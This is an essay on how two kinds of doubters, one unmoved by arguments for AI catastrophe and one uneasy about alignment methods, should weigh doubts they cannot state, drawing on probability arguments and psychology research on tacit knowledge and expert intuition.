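The policy does not settle which belief to keep. Alexander relied on experts on the Bronze Age rather than on a gut feeling about it. A reader who ignores the argument for catastrophe must still take into account that many well-informed people accept it, and the policy does not support the feeling that they are wrong.

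The uneasy researcher has less excuse for ignoring arguments. Alexander reserves that policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, and alignment is the researcher's own field. If the researcher examines a colleague's case for a method and finds no flaw, that should count for something. It counts for less when the case depends on how systems far more capable than today's will behave, because nobody has yet been able to learn how often convincing arguments of this kind turn out to be wrong.

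Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse to be argued into strange beliefs, since otherwise any swindler could persuade them. He is also glad that some people never acquire this habit. They are more likely to end up believing fringe theorists such as Velikovsky, but they are also the only people who can discover that something everyone accepts is false.

### Rejecting a premise because the conclusion is incredible

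A doubter who trusts their own reasoning can treat their doubt about an argument's conclusion as a reason to reject one of its premises. A valid argument shows only that you can't consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion. If two people agree that A implies B, one may accept A and conclude B, while the other denies B and concludes that A is false. Philosophers call the second move a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who used it against the claim that nobody can know an external world exists. He was more certain that he had a hand than he was of any premise in the sceptics' arguments.

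Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems absurd is legitimate, but how strange the conclusion seems is a poor guide to when this will work. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, takes an example from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If some fraction squared gives 2, then some whole number is both even and odd. Mathematicians find that absurd and conclude there is no such fraction. If some number squared gives −1, then it is neither positive, negative nor zero. That sounds just as absurd, but mathematicians accepted it, and imaginary numbers turned out to be extremely useful.

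Gwern also warns that the shift can be used to justify fanaticism. Alvin Plantinga compares a Christian's faith in the resurrection to the memory of an innocent defendant, who may go on believing in their innocence despite convincing evidence of guilt. But the defendant remembers what they did and Moore could see his hand, whereas the unmoved reader is certain about the effects of machines that nobody has built. It is hard to see what could make that certainty as secure as theirs.

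Anyone who makes the shift also has to revise other beliefs to match. Suppose a case for catastrophe has five steps, and the reader gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so catastrophe is at least that likely. To stay at 5%, the reader would have to lower each step to about 55%. A reader who doubts every step that much can fault the argument after all.

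Sempere suggests that the concepts in arguments for AI risk may be too imprecise to support such long chains of reasoning, which would be a reason to doubt the conclusion even if one can't identify a weak step. Many of the arguments Sempere had absorbed were about something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules. Current AI works differently, and Sempere was unsure which of the old worries still applied. Sempere also accepted that an arbitrarily powerful machine would be dangerous, but doubted that this showed much about the next few decades, when the same dangers might first appear in milder forms.

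Sempere draws a comparison with Georgism, the proposal to fund government entirely from a tax on land values. The supply of land is fixed, so the tax seems unable to distort anyone's decisions, and this reasoning has persuaded many people. But someone has to measure the value of the land separately from whatever stands on it, and that measurement may reintroduce the inefficiency.

Doubts of this kind justify a lower estimate, but perhaps not as low as the unmoved reader wants. Sempere recommends separating the probability an argument gives from the probability that its concepts hold up. Suppose the case for catastrophe implies an 80% chance if it is sound, and the reader would otherwise put the chance at 2%. A reader who thinks the case has a 30% chance of being sound should then be at about 25%:

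0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 2% ≈ 25%

To stay at 5%, the reader must give the case less than a 4% chance of being sound, which is very confident for someone who has found no mistake in it. Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, which on these invented figures implies roughly a 10% chance that the case is sound.

The case for the field's main alignment methods also relies on a chain of imperfect concepts. It assumes that a system's behaviour in tests shows what it will do in use, and that methods which work on present systems will carry over to more capable ones. The uneasy researcher can reasonably distrust both assumptions, but keeping a low estimate of success again requires high confidence that the case is unsound. If the chance of success is 80% when the case is sound and 5% otherwise, a researcher whose overall estimate stays at 10% must be about 93% sure that the case is unsound.

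Sempere was willing to trust the unease over the stated reasons, out of worry that putting a feeling into words would produce rationalizations. This is honest, but nobody can answer an unease the way they can answer a stated reason. Sempere noticed this problem too, suspecting at the end of the essay that other people's arguments might no longer be able to change the conclusion.

### Who stays in the field to argue

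A reader who can't answer the specialists may suspect that more work has gone into the arguments on one side. Sempere thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for AI danger, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against. Sempere linked to a blog post on the subject by Philip Trammell.

An invented example shows how far self-selection can distort opinion in a field. A thousand people hear an argument that something is dangerous. A hundred find it plausible, and 20 of them go on to work on the subject. Of the 900 who find it implausible, only nine do, because few people devote a career to a danger they don't believe in. As a result, 20 of the 29 people in the field find the argument plausible, compared with 10% of everyone who heard it.

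| | Find the argument plausible | Find it implausible |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear it | 100 | 900 |
| People who then join the field | 20 | 9 |

Only 10% of those who heard the argument found it plausible, but 20% of that group became specialists, compared with 1% of the rest. This difference multiplied the odds in the argument's favour by 20, from 1:9 to 20:9, so 69% of specialists now favour it, although nobody has learned anything or behaved badly.

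The written arguments will be lopsided too. Hanson (2022), in *Argument Selection Bias*, says that people often form a belief by adding up the arguments they know on each side, weighted by strength. If each specialist produces one good argument a year, after ten years there will be 200 in favour and 90 against, and a newcomer who adds them up will side with the majority.

Sempere quotes a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety who compares the AI risk debate to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it, so the defenders have an answer prepared for every common objection and feel that they are winning. Similarly, people who think AI risk is nonsense work on something else. Their offhand objections have good rebuttals, but they might have found much better objections if they had spent years on the question. Sempere adds that specialists meet critics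 one at a time, and each critic raises a different objection and loses the exchange. The objections might carry more weight together.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong. The same forecaster pointed out that defenders of evolution also have prepared answers to every creationist objection, and evolution is true. But selection makes a headcount of specialists much weaker evidence. People who changed their minds after joining are better evidence. If six of the nine sceptics became believers and only one of the twenty believers became a sceptic, the split would be 25 to 4, and selection at entry could not explain the shift, though social pressure still could. Sempere noticed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, and took this as a bad sign.

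Selection effects also lend some support to the uneasy researcher's doubt. People who think a method is hopeless seldom join the team that works on it, so the team's confidence is partly a result of who applied. But the researcher did join, and began to doubt the method while working on it. Self-selection can't explain that doubt, because it favors people inclined to believe in the method. The unmoved reader's doubt is more ordinary, since that reader heard the argument and was never persuaded.

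### What failed rebuttals are worth

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI risk for many years, draws the opposite lesson from the shortage of good objections. In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, he says that your own failure to find a flaw in an argument means little, but that you should believe it more when many able and motivated critics have failed to refute it. He reasons that if a successful criticism would have lowered your belief, a failed one has to raise it. He attributed 30% of the strength of the case for AI risk to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of its critics.

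When critics fail to find a flaw in an argument, how much your belief in it should rise depends on how hard they tried. Suppose you give an argument a 20% chance of being sound. A serious critic would find a flaw half the time if there was one, and would mistakenly report one 10% of the time if there wasn't. The chance that this critic reports no flaw is 0.9 if the argument is sound and 0.5 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.8, so your credence rises to about 31%. Now suppose the critic spent only an afternoon on the argument, and would have found a real flaw 10% of the time and an imaginary one 5% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.9, and your credence rises to only about 21%. If critics of AI risk mostly leave the subject early, as the selection story suggests, many of their failures to find a flaw are like the second case.

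Readers of Armstrong's post also pointed out that he was defending the argument himself, and that people tend to find objections to their own beliefs unconvincing. Armstrong accepted that his assessment was a personal judgement others need not share. One reader observed that if failing to refute an argument supports it, then its failure to convince experts must count against it. Armstrong agreed, but thought this a small worry because few experts had examined the case properly.

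Another reader asked whether good criticisms would ever become public, and Armstrong thought it reasonable to assume they would. That assumption is now doubtful for criticism of AI companies' methods. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, and communications teams may object to work that could alarm the public or help a competitor. Dutilh Novaes (2023), who once defended the general view that argument improves people's beliefs, holds that it does so only when conditions ensure a good-faith exchange, as among mathematicians. The lack of published objections to a company's methods should therefore reassure an uneasy researcher there less than Armstrong's rule suggests.

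Neither doubter can use the rule in their own favour. Nobody can try to refute a doubt until it is stated, so an unstated doubt has survived no criticism, however long the doubter has held it.

### Being surprised by events one had predicted

Carlsmith was once much like the unmoved reader. On first hearing about AI risk in 2013, Carlsmith laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. Carlsmith later accepted the arguments, and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2017 and 2018, but still felt no fear. At the time, this lack of fear seemed to Carlsmith an important sign that something might be wrong with the arguments. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Carlsmith explains why it no longer seemed to be one.

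The main reason was a series of surprises at things Carlsmith had already expected. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but still felt a jolt when trying the new ones, as if learning for the first time that the technology was real. A friend had remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith had agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Seeing a picture of this made Carlsmith more inclined to believe that our own world is a simulation. But the picture should have changed almost nothing, because Carlsmith would already have given a very high probability to somebody running an experiment like this.

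If a person's feeling changes when something they expected happens, it did not reflect what they already knew. Carlsmith compares this to young men who go to war knowing that friends will die, and are shocked when it happens. People can also feel strongly that they will never die, but they don't treat that feeling as evidence.

An unmoved reader can test the doubt by writing down what AI systems will probably be able to do in a year or two, then seeing whether the doubt weakens when they do it. If it does, it should have been weaker from the start. This test is limited because someone can be badly wrong about how capable AI will become, as Carlsmith's feelings were, and still be right that capable AI won't kill everybody.

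Fear can mislead in the same way. Someone with a flying phobia knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate beforehand because of that. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalls growing up mostly optimistic about science and technology but also worried about nuclear war, overpopulation and acid rain. Many of the direst predictions did not come true, sometimes because people solved the problem in ways that few had foreseen. Nielsen came to see a kind of hubris in pessimism, because it is easy to mistake "my friends and I know of no solution" for "there is no solution". The uneasy researcher should ask whether they feel that current methods will fail only because nobody they work with knows how to fix them.

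### How far you can expect your own credence to move

Carlsmith also uses probability theory to test whether a low estimate is one its owner really believes. Suppose your credence in catastrophe is now *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will one day reach some higher level *r*. Imagine writing down your credence on the first day it reaches *r*, or at the end of your life if it never does. The average of all the figures you might write down, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal *p*. If it were higher, you would already expect better-informed versions of yourself to be more worried on average, and you should be more worried now. The futures in which you reach *r* contribute at least *q* × *r* to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So

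*p* ≥ *q* × *r*, and therefore *q* ≤ *p* ÷ *r*

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, because 0.1 ÷ 10 is 0.01. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that such estimates make good methodological sense, once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who accepts that estimate should give themselves at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%.

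By the same rule, people who are nearly certain of doom must be nearly certain that they will never find much reason for hope. An uneasy researcher who gives the field's methods a 10% chance of working can allow at most a 20% chance of one day thinking success as likely as failure. If the researcher privately expects a few good results to restore their confidence, their real estimate is already above 10%.

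Carlsmith failed this test in a 2021 report, which put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65%. So if such systems were built, the chance of catastrophe would be 5 ÷ 65, or about 8%. Carlsmith soon realized that anyone who saw machines outperform humans in science and strategy would be more frightened than an 8% chance implies, and more than doubled the 5% estimate.

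You can sometimes predict which way your opinion will move, though people often take this reasoning to rule that out. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, you should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise your confidence to 100%. The 1% chance that your confidence will fall to zero balances the 99% chance that it will rise by one percentage point.

A person can even expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You should expect to pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who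 thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive but will probably be safe is in a similar position. Their worry should rise as the technology arrives, and fall later if things go well.

Suppose a reader unmoved by the argument gives catastrophe a 5% chance and advanced AI a 50% chance, and thinks there is no danger without such AI. When it arrives, the reader's estimate of catastrophe should rise only to 10%. If it instead jumps to 40%, and the reader has learned nothing else surprising, the original 5% was too low. Carlsmith does not think the reader should then keep a low estimate just to be consistent. People don't carry a complete set of probabilities in their heads, and an old estimate may have been a mistake, in which case it is best to say "oops" and revise it.

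The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed his position in November 2026. In June 2025, he had thought it was hard to get humanlike work out of language models because they lacked some basic abilities (Patel, 2025), and in early 2026 he still put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Progress in mathematics influenced him most, because models had gone in about three years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

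Patel gave reasons for being sceptical about timing, so the case shows how a stated doubt, rather than an unexplained one, can change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintained that current models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than humans at almost everything, but no longer assumed that they would need those abilities before they could speed up AI research, which has many clear measures of success. Because Patel had stated the reason, readers can see which part of it failed. If the unmoved reader, who gave no reason, changes position, no one, including that reader, will be able to tell what was wrong with the doubt.

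Some of the evidence that changed people's views that autumn was predictable. After three months inside Anthropic, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what else people had expected such a report to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that many of the new forecasts were late corrections and that some people were now overreacting. Others changed their views less in response to the same events. In a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI before 2029, one that would surpass every human expert, at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI timelines, put it above 50%. Patel's change of mind is therefore weak evidence that other sceptics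 were wrong, and even weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

### Why neither side has a decisive argument

In physics, the evidence eventually forced people to accept that time passes at different rates for different observers, even though it felt wrong. Nielsen expected something similar in the debate about AI catastrophe, but found that people seldom changed their minds on the main question. He first blamed poor work, but after several months of reading and discussion he decided that the subject itself makes strong arguments hard to produce. He gave three reasons, which he called persuasion paradoxes.

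- The most direct way to show that AI could cause extinction would be to describe in detail how, but a convincing recipe for extinction would itself create the danger.
- A really strong argument would lead people to prevent the catastrophe, and so help to make its own prediction false.
- Any route to catastrophe that a human can describe in full does not need superhuman intelligence, so the routes that matter most are the ones nobody can describe.

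These obstacles would exist whether or not the danger was real, so the vagueness of the case for catastrophe is little evidence either way. A reader who complains that nobody explains exactly how AI would kill everyone is right, but would be about equally right in a world heading for disaster. The paradoxes don't strengthen the case either, because believers in any secret or unimaginable threat could excuse a lack of detail in the same way. Nielsen thinks that without good arguments people fall back on "vibe and tribe", and that usually only a change in what their friends think will change their minds.

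The uneasy researcher can use the third paradox to defend part of the doubt. Nobody can spell out how a much more intelligent system would get round a safety method, so the researcher's failure to do so is not a strong objection to the doubt. But the researcher can also attack the method directly on today's systems. A researcher who expects the method to fail on those systems, but has spent months trying to break it without success, should become less sure of the doubt.

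## Studies of knowledge people cannot put into words

Neither of the two doubters can give a reason for their doubt, and a critic may take that as a sign that there isn't one. Whether the critic is right depends on how often people know things they can't explain, and on what happens when someone presses them for an explanation.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how and can ride well even with a wrong theory of it. They rely on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole. Polanyi argues that they would ride worse if they attended to the movements instead, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

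People recognise things in much the same way. Almost any description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, but you can pick the friend out at a glance. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from textbooks, but they have to see patients to learn to recognise them. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to expect a shock when they saw one of those syllables, but picked out the wrong syllables when asked which they were.

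In each of these cases, people prove their knowledge by what they do. The cyclist stays upright, and the people in the experiment brace themselves at the right moment. An unexplained doubt about AI comes with no such proof. Polanyi's examples show that someone can know a thing without being able to say how, but most people who can't explain a belief may still not know that it is true.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, perhaps because the person who has it is keeping it secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's practices. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but only someone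 who shares the community's standards can judge how much a finished loaf may vary. Collins thinks nobody yet knows how to put this last kind fully into words.

The uneasy researcher's doubt could be relational knowledge, which the right question might draw out. It could also be collective knowledge, a sense of what a healthy research programme looks like, picked up over years in laboratories. Collins notes that all three kinds feel the same to the person who has them, so the researcher can only find out which kind it is by trying to state the doubt.

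### Building a laser from instructions

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Its builders had gone ahead despite being told that the principle could not work. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed all seven for *The TEA Set* (1974), along with the North American laboratories that supplied their information.

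Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a TEA laser.

The instructions for building the laser left out details that seemed unimportant. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which resists changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

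Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do so could not overcome the difficulties. Two others built working lasers with less precise electrodes. One filed them roughly to shape using templates, and the other, an American laboratory, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

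This is a small study, and secrecy explains part of the result. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins later accepted that much of what the builders lacked was relational knowledge, and Pinch (2013) has questioned the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples. But even scientists who hid nothing could leave out an important detail because they didn't know it was important. One of them had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

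Collins could tell who knew how to build a TEA laser because a working one made the laboratory wall smoke. He then tried to repeat the study with physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors, but couldn't. They disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything yet, so nobody could say which of them had the skill. The uneasy researcher's doubt is closer to the laser case if it concerns how a method performs on present systems. It is closer to the detector case if it concerns systems that nobody has built, as the unmoved reader's doubt about catastrophe nearly always does.

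An onlooker can sometimes judge an expert's tacit skill before the main result is known. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Moscow group that had reported for about 20 years that vibrating sapphire crystals took far longer to settle than Western physicists had measured. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a long settling time on either visit. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal the Russian had left behind, and none worked. He then told them that this crystal was a poor one after all.

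Such an excuse would have discredited many disputed claims, but the Glasgow physicists still trusted him. He had predicted that a change to the apparatus would make things worse, and when they made the change, it did. He visited again in the summer of 1999, and together they got the high reading. A funder could similarly test the uneasy researcher by asking for predictions about small experiments and checking how many come true.

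### Whether people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked.

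In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the questions, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. But students tended to explain their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what influences people, much as an outsider would.

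That conclusion has held up only in part. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. If so, a shopper who mentioned quality was truthfully reporting the comparison they had made. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking at the time, but are less reliable when they explain it afterwards. This suggests that someone with a doubt would do better to write it down when it arises than to reconstruct it months later.

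Giving reasons can also change the judgment itself. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average was 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had come up with reasons that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to fit. The sample was small, and it is debatable whether a student who disagrees with a trained taster is wrong.

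The evidence on memory for faces is much better. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported an effect they called verbal overshadowing. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then wrote a description of the robber. The people who described him picked him out of a line-up about 25 percentage points less often than people who had done an unrelated writing task.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up, and registered their plans before collecting any data. By mistake, the first version had people describe the robber straight after the video, then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. Twenty-two of the laboratories also ran a second version, in which people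 did the crossword first and described the robber just before the line-up. In that version, the drop was 16 percentage points. The effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing. The robber was in every line-up, so the drop may also have occurred because describing him made people more cautious about choosing anyone, without damaging their memory of his face.

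These results give some support to Sempere's worry that putting an unease into words would produce rationalizations. But most people can judge jams and faces much better than they can describe them. People encounter the case for AI catastrophe, or for an alignment method, mostly in words, so stating a doubt about it probably does less harm. As a precaution, a doubter can write down how strong the doubt is before looking for reasons. If they find only weak reasons and the doubt then fades, the earlier estimate may be the better one.

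### What the neonatal nurses had noticed

Premature babies can die within hours of developing a blood infection, and laboratory tests may take a day or more to confirm one. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes recognise the infection before tests detect it. According to the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), the nurses couldn't at first describe how they did it.

In *Critical Decision Method* (1993), Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter tried to identify the cues nurses use to recognise infections in babies. They interviewed 17 nurses, who averaged about 13 years' experience, including eight years in neonatal care. They asked each nurse about particular babies rather than how to recognise an infection in general.

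One nurse was supervising a newer colleague when a baby caught her eye as she walked past. Its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly looked slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. Her colleague had seen most of these signs but had not connected them. She thought the baby was just sleepy, and had turned up the heat in the incubator when she noticed its temperature falling. The experienced nurse put the signs together and fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at once.

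The interviews produced 70 cues, 25 of which were not in the medical research or training literature. These 25 included changes in muscle tone, swelling, problems with clotting, and what nurses called "sick" eyes. Some cues were the opposite of those in adults. An adult with an infection tends to become irritable, whereas a premature baby may stop crying when picked up. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) later interviewed neonatal nurses about a serious bowel disease and also found knowledge missing from nursing textbooks. This was not a fully independent check, because Militello worked for Klein's company, which had developed this kind of interview.

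The technique is called the critical decision method. A typical interview has five steps:

1. The expert chooses a difficult case in which their own judgment affected what happened.
2. The expert tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then tells it back, and the expert corrects it.
3. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert's understanding changed or they could have acted differently.
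4. They go back over each of these points. The interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what it reminded them of, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered doing.
5. The interviewer changes the story. Would a beginner have noticed the same thing? If the baby's temperature had been steady, would the nurse still have fetched the doctor?

The method asks people to remember an event rather than explain themselves, which makes it harder to answer with a general theory. But it still depends on memory, and a nurse who knows that a baby had an infection may recall signs she barely noticed at the time. The interviews also concentrated on cases in which the nurses had been right, so they can't show how often a nurse had the same feeling about a healthy baby. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a 2026 review, found 11 papers on senior nurses' intuition about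 patients who were getting worse. It can't show how often nurses had false alarms either, because those papers record what nurses think of their intuition.

Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) did count the false alarms, in a Belgian study of 3,890 children who saw a doctor in primary care. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors recorded their clinical impression and any gut feeling that a child was seriously ill even though the examination suggested otherwise. They judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling for two of the six (33%) and for 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%), a likelihood ratio of about 25.

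Few written arguments about AI could have a ratio that high. But 44 of the 46 alarms were false, because serious infections were so rare among these children. The feeling was still worth acting on because a second look at a child takes little time. Intuition needs feedback to become accurate, and these doctors saw many sick children and usually learned what happened to them. Neither doubter has had similar feedback about AI catastrophe, so the doctors' ratio can't be applied to their doubts.

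Either doubter could still be interviewed as the nurses were. The uneasy researcher might pick a meeting where colleagues welcomed a result that dismayed the researcher, then work out what about the result was dismaying and what would have been reassuring. The unmoved reader could go back to the point where the argument stopped being convincing. The reader may find a real reason for doubt there, such as a resemblance to confident forecasts that failed in the reader's own profession, or may find only that the passage sounded like science fiction.

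### Imagining that the plan has failed

The critical decision method examines past events. Gary Klein, who helped develop it, also devised the premortem, which draws out doubts about a plan before anyone carries it out. *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes the steps. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project went ahead and failed completely, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason each until every reason is listed, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can voice a doubt without seeming disloyal.

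There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Klein claims that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. Their experiments did not measure whether the reasons were correct. They found that people explained an outcome more fully when they took it to be certain, and that certainty mattered more than whether the outcome was in the past or the future.

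Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or simply criticised it. That helps if people start out overconfident, but a premortem would probably lower their confidence in a good plan too.

A premortem could help the uneasy researcher's whole team, since other members may also have unspoken doubts. The unmoved reader should do the exercise twice, first imagining that AI has caused no catastrophe by 2060, then imagining that it has. If reasons for both outcomes come equally easily, they favour neither.

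### What a failure to explain is worth

An invented example shows how much a doubter's silence should count against the doubt. Suppose an onlooker thinks 30% of such doubts are sound. When asked for reasons on the spot, 60% of people with a sound doubt can't give any, compared with 80% of people with an unsound one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers the chance that the doubt is sound only from 30% to about 24%.

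An onlooker learns more from a long, careful interview. Suppose that after one, only 20% of people with sound doubts still have no reason to give, compared with 60% of people with unsound doubts. The other 40% of the unsound group have convinced themselves of a reason. If the doubter still has none, the likelihood ratio is one third, and the chance that the doubt is sound falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the doubter gives a reason, the ratio is 2, and the chance rises only to about 46%, because a reason that turns up late may be invented.

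Stating the reason for a doubt is worthwhile largely because the onlooker can then test it. The doubter can also check whether that reason was really behind the doubt. If someone answers the reason convincingly and the doubt doesn't weaken at all, the doubt probably rested on something else. This seems to have been true of Benson-Tilsen's objectors to reprogenetics, who gave up one concern only to raise another.

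*In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (existential risk) argues for working through such doubts in public. The post grew out of a conversation with a respected professional in the field who believed the arguments but didn't feel their force the way they felt the importance of poverty or animal welfare. Its author thinks protecting humanity from existential risks should be among the top priorities of our time, but still encourages people with such doubts to name them, discuss them and write about them. Doing so gives everyone a previously unstated criticism if the gut reaction is right about something, and otherwise lets others who share the reaction see how one person worked through it.

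The post adds that people who use arguments to override their gut probably won't be good at keeping track of what matters most in their daily work. It also suggests that doubts about existential risk go unexplored because nobody has first-hand experience of an existential catastrophe. People therefore learn about the subject through explicit arguments, and forget that they might know something relevant that they haven't put into words. The author accepts that gut feelings deserve less trust on this subject than in most other fields.

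Publishing a doubt has benefits whether or not the doubt proves correct. But publishing also makes later reports of the same doubt less independent, unless readers write down their own impressions before reading about it.

One commenter, who works full-time on existential risk, agreed with the post but did not think analysis could settle such doubts, because the subject is too complicated for any human mind to fully work out. The commenter said that in most professions, predecessors or managers have already decided which work is worth doing. A plumber can rely on business models that other plumbers have tried, but people in alignment mostly have to decide for themselves what is worth doing. The commenter guessed that most of them spend too little time on this question, while others are so absorbed in their doubts that they get little done.

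## Studies of when expert intuition is accurate

An unexplained doubt may still be good evidence if the person who has it is usually right about such things. Psychologists have spent decades working out who those people are. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared the answers of two rival traditions. Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals with excellent intuition, such as the neonatal nurses, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. They expected to disagree about a great deal but mostly agreed.

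### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make good decisions without time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was all they needed. The researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare those.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It has five steps:

1. The commander recognises the fire as similar to others they have fought, heard about or imagined.
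2. The resemblance brings a plausible plan to mind.
3. The commander runs the plan through in imagination to see whether it would work in this building.
4. If it would, the crew carries it out. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it.
5. If no easy adjustment will do, the commander turns to the next most plausible plan and tests that.

The first two steps are intuitive and the third is deliberate, so even a very experienced commander checks a hunch, however briefly, before acting on it.

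The model grew out of research on chess. Strong players see a good move quickly because they recognise the position, and William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that, after a brief look at a board, masters remembered the pieces better than novices did if the position came from a real game, but not if the pieces were placed at random. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If so, a hunch can be skilled only when the situation contains a real cue and the person has learned what that cue means.

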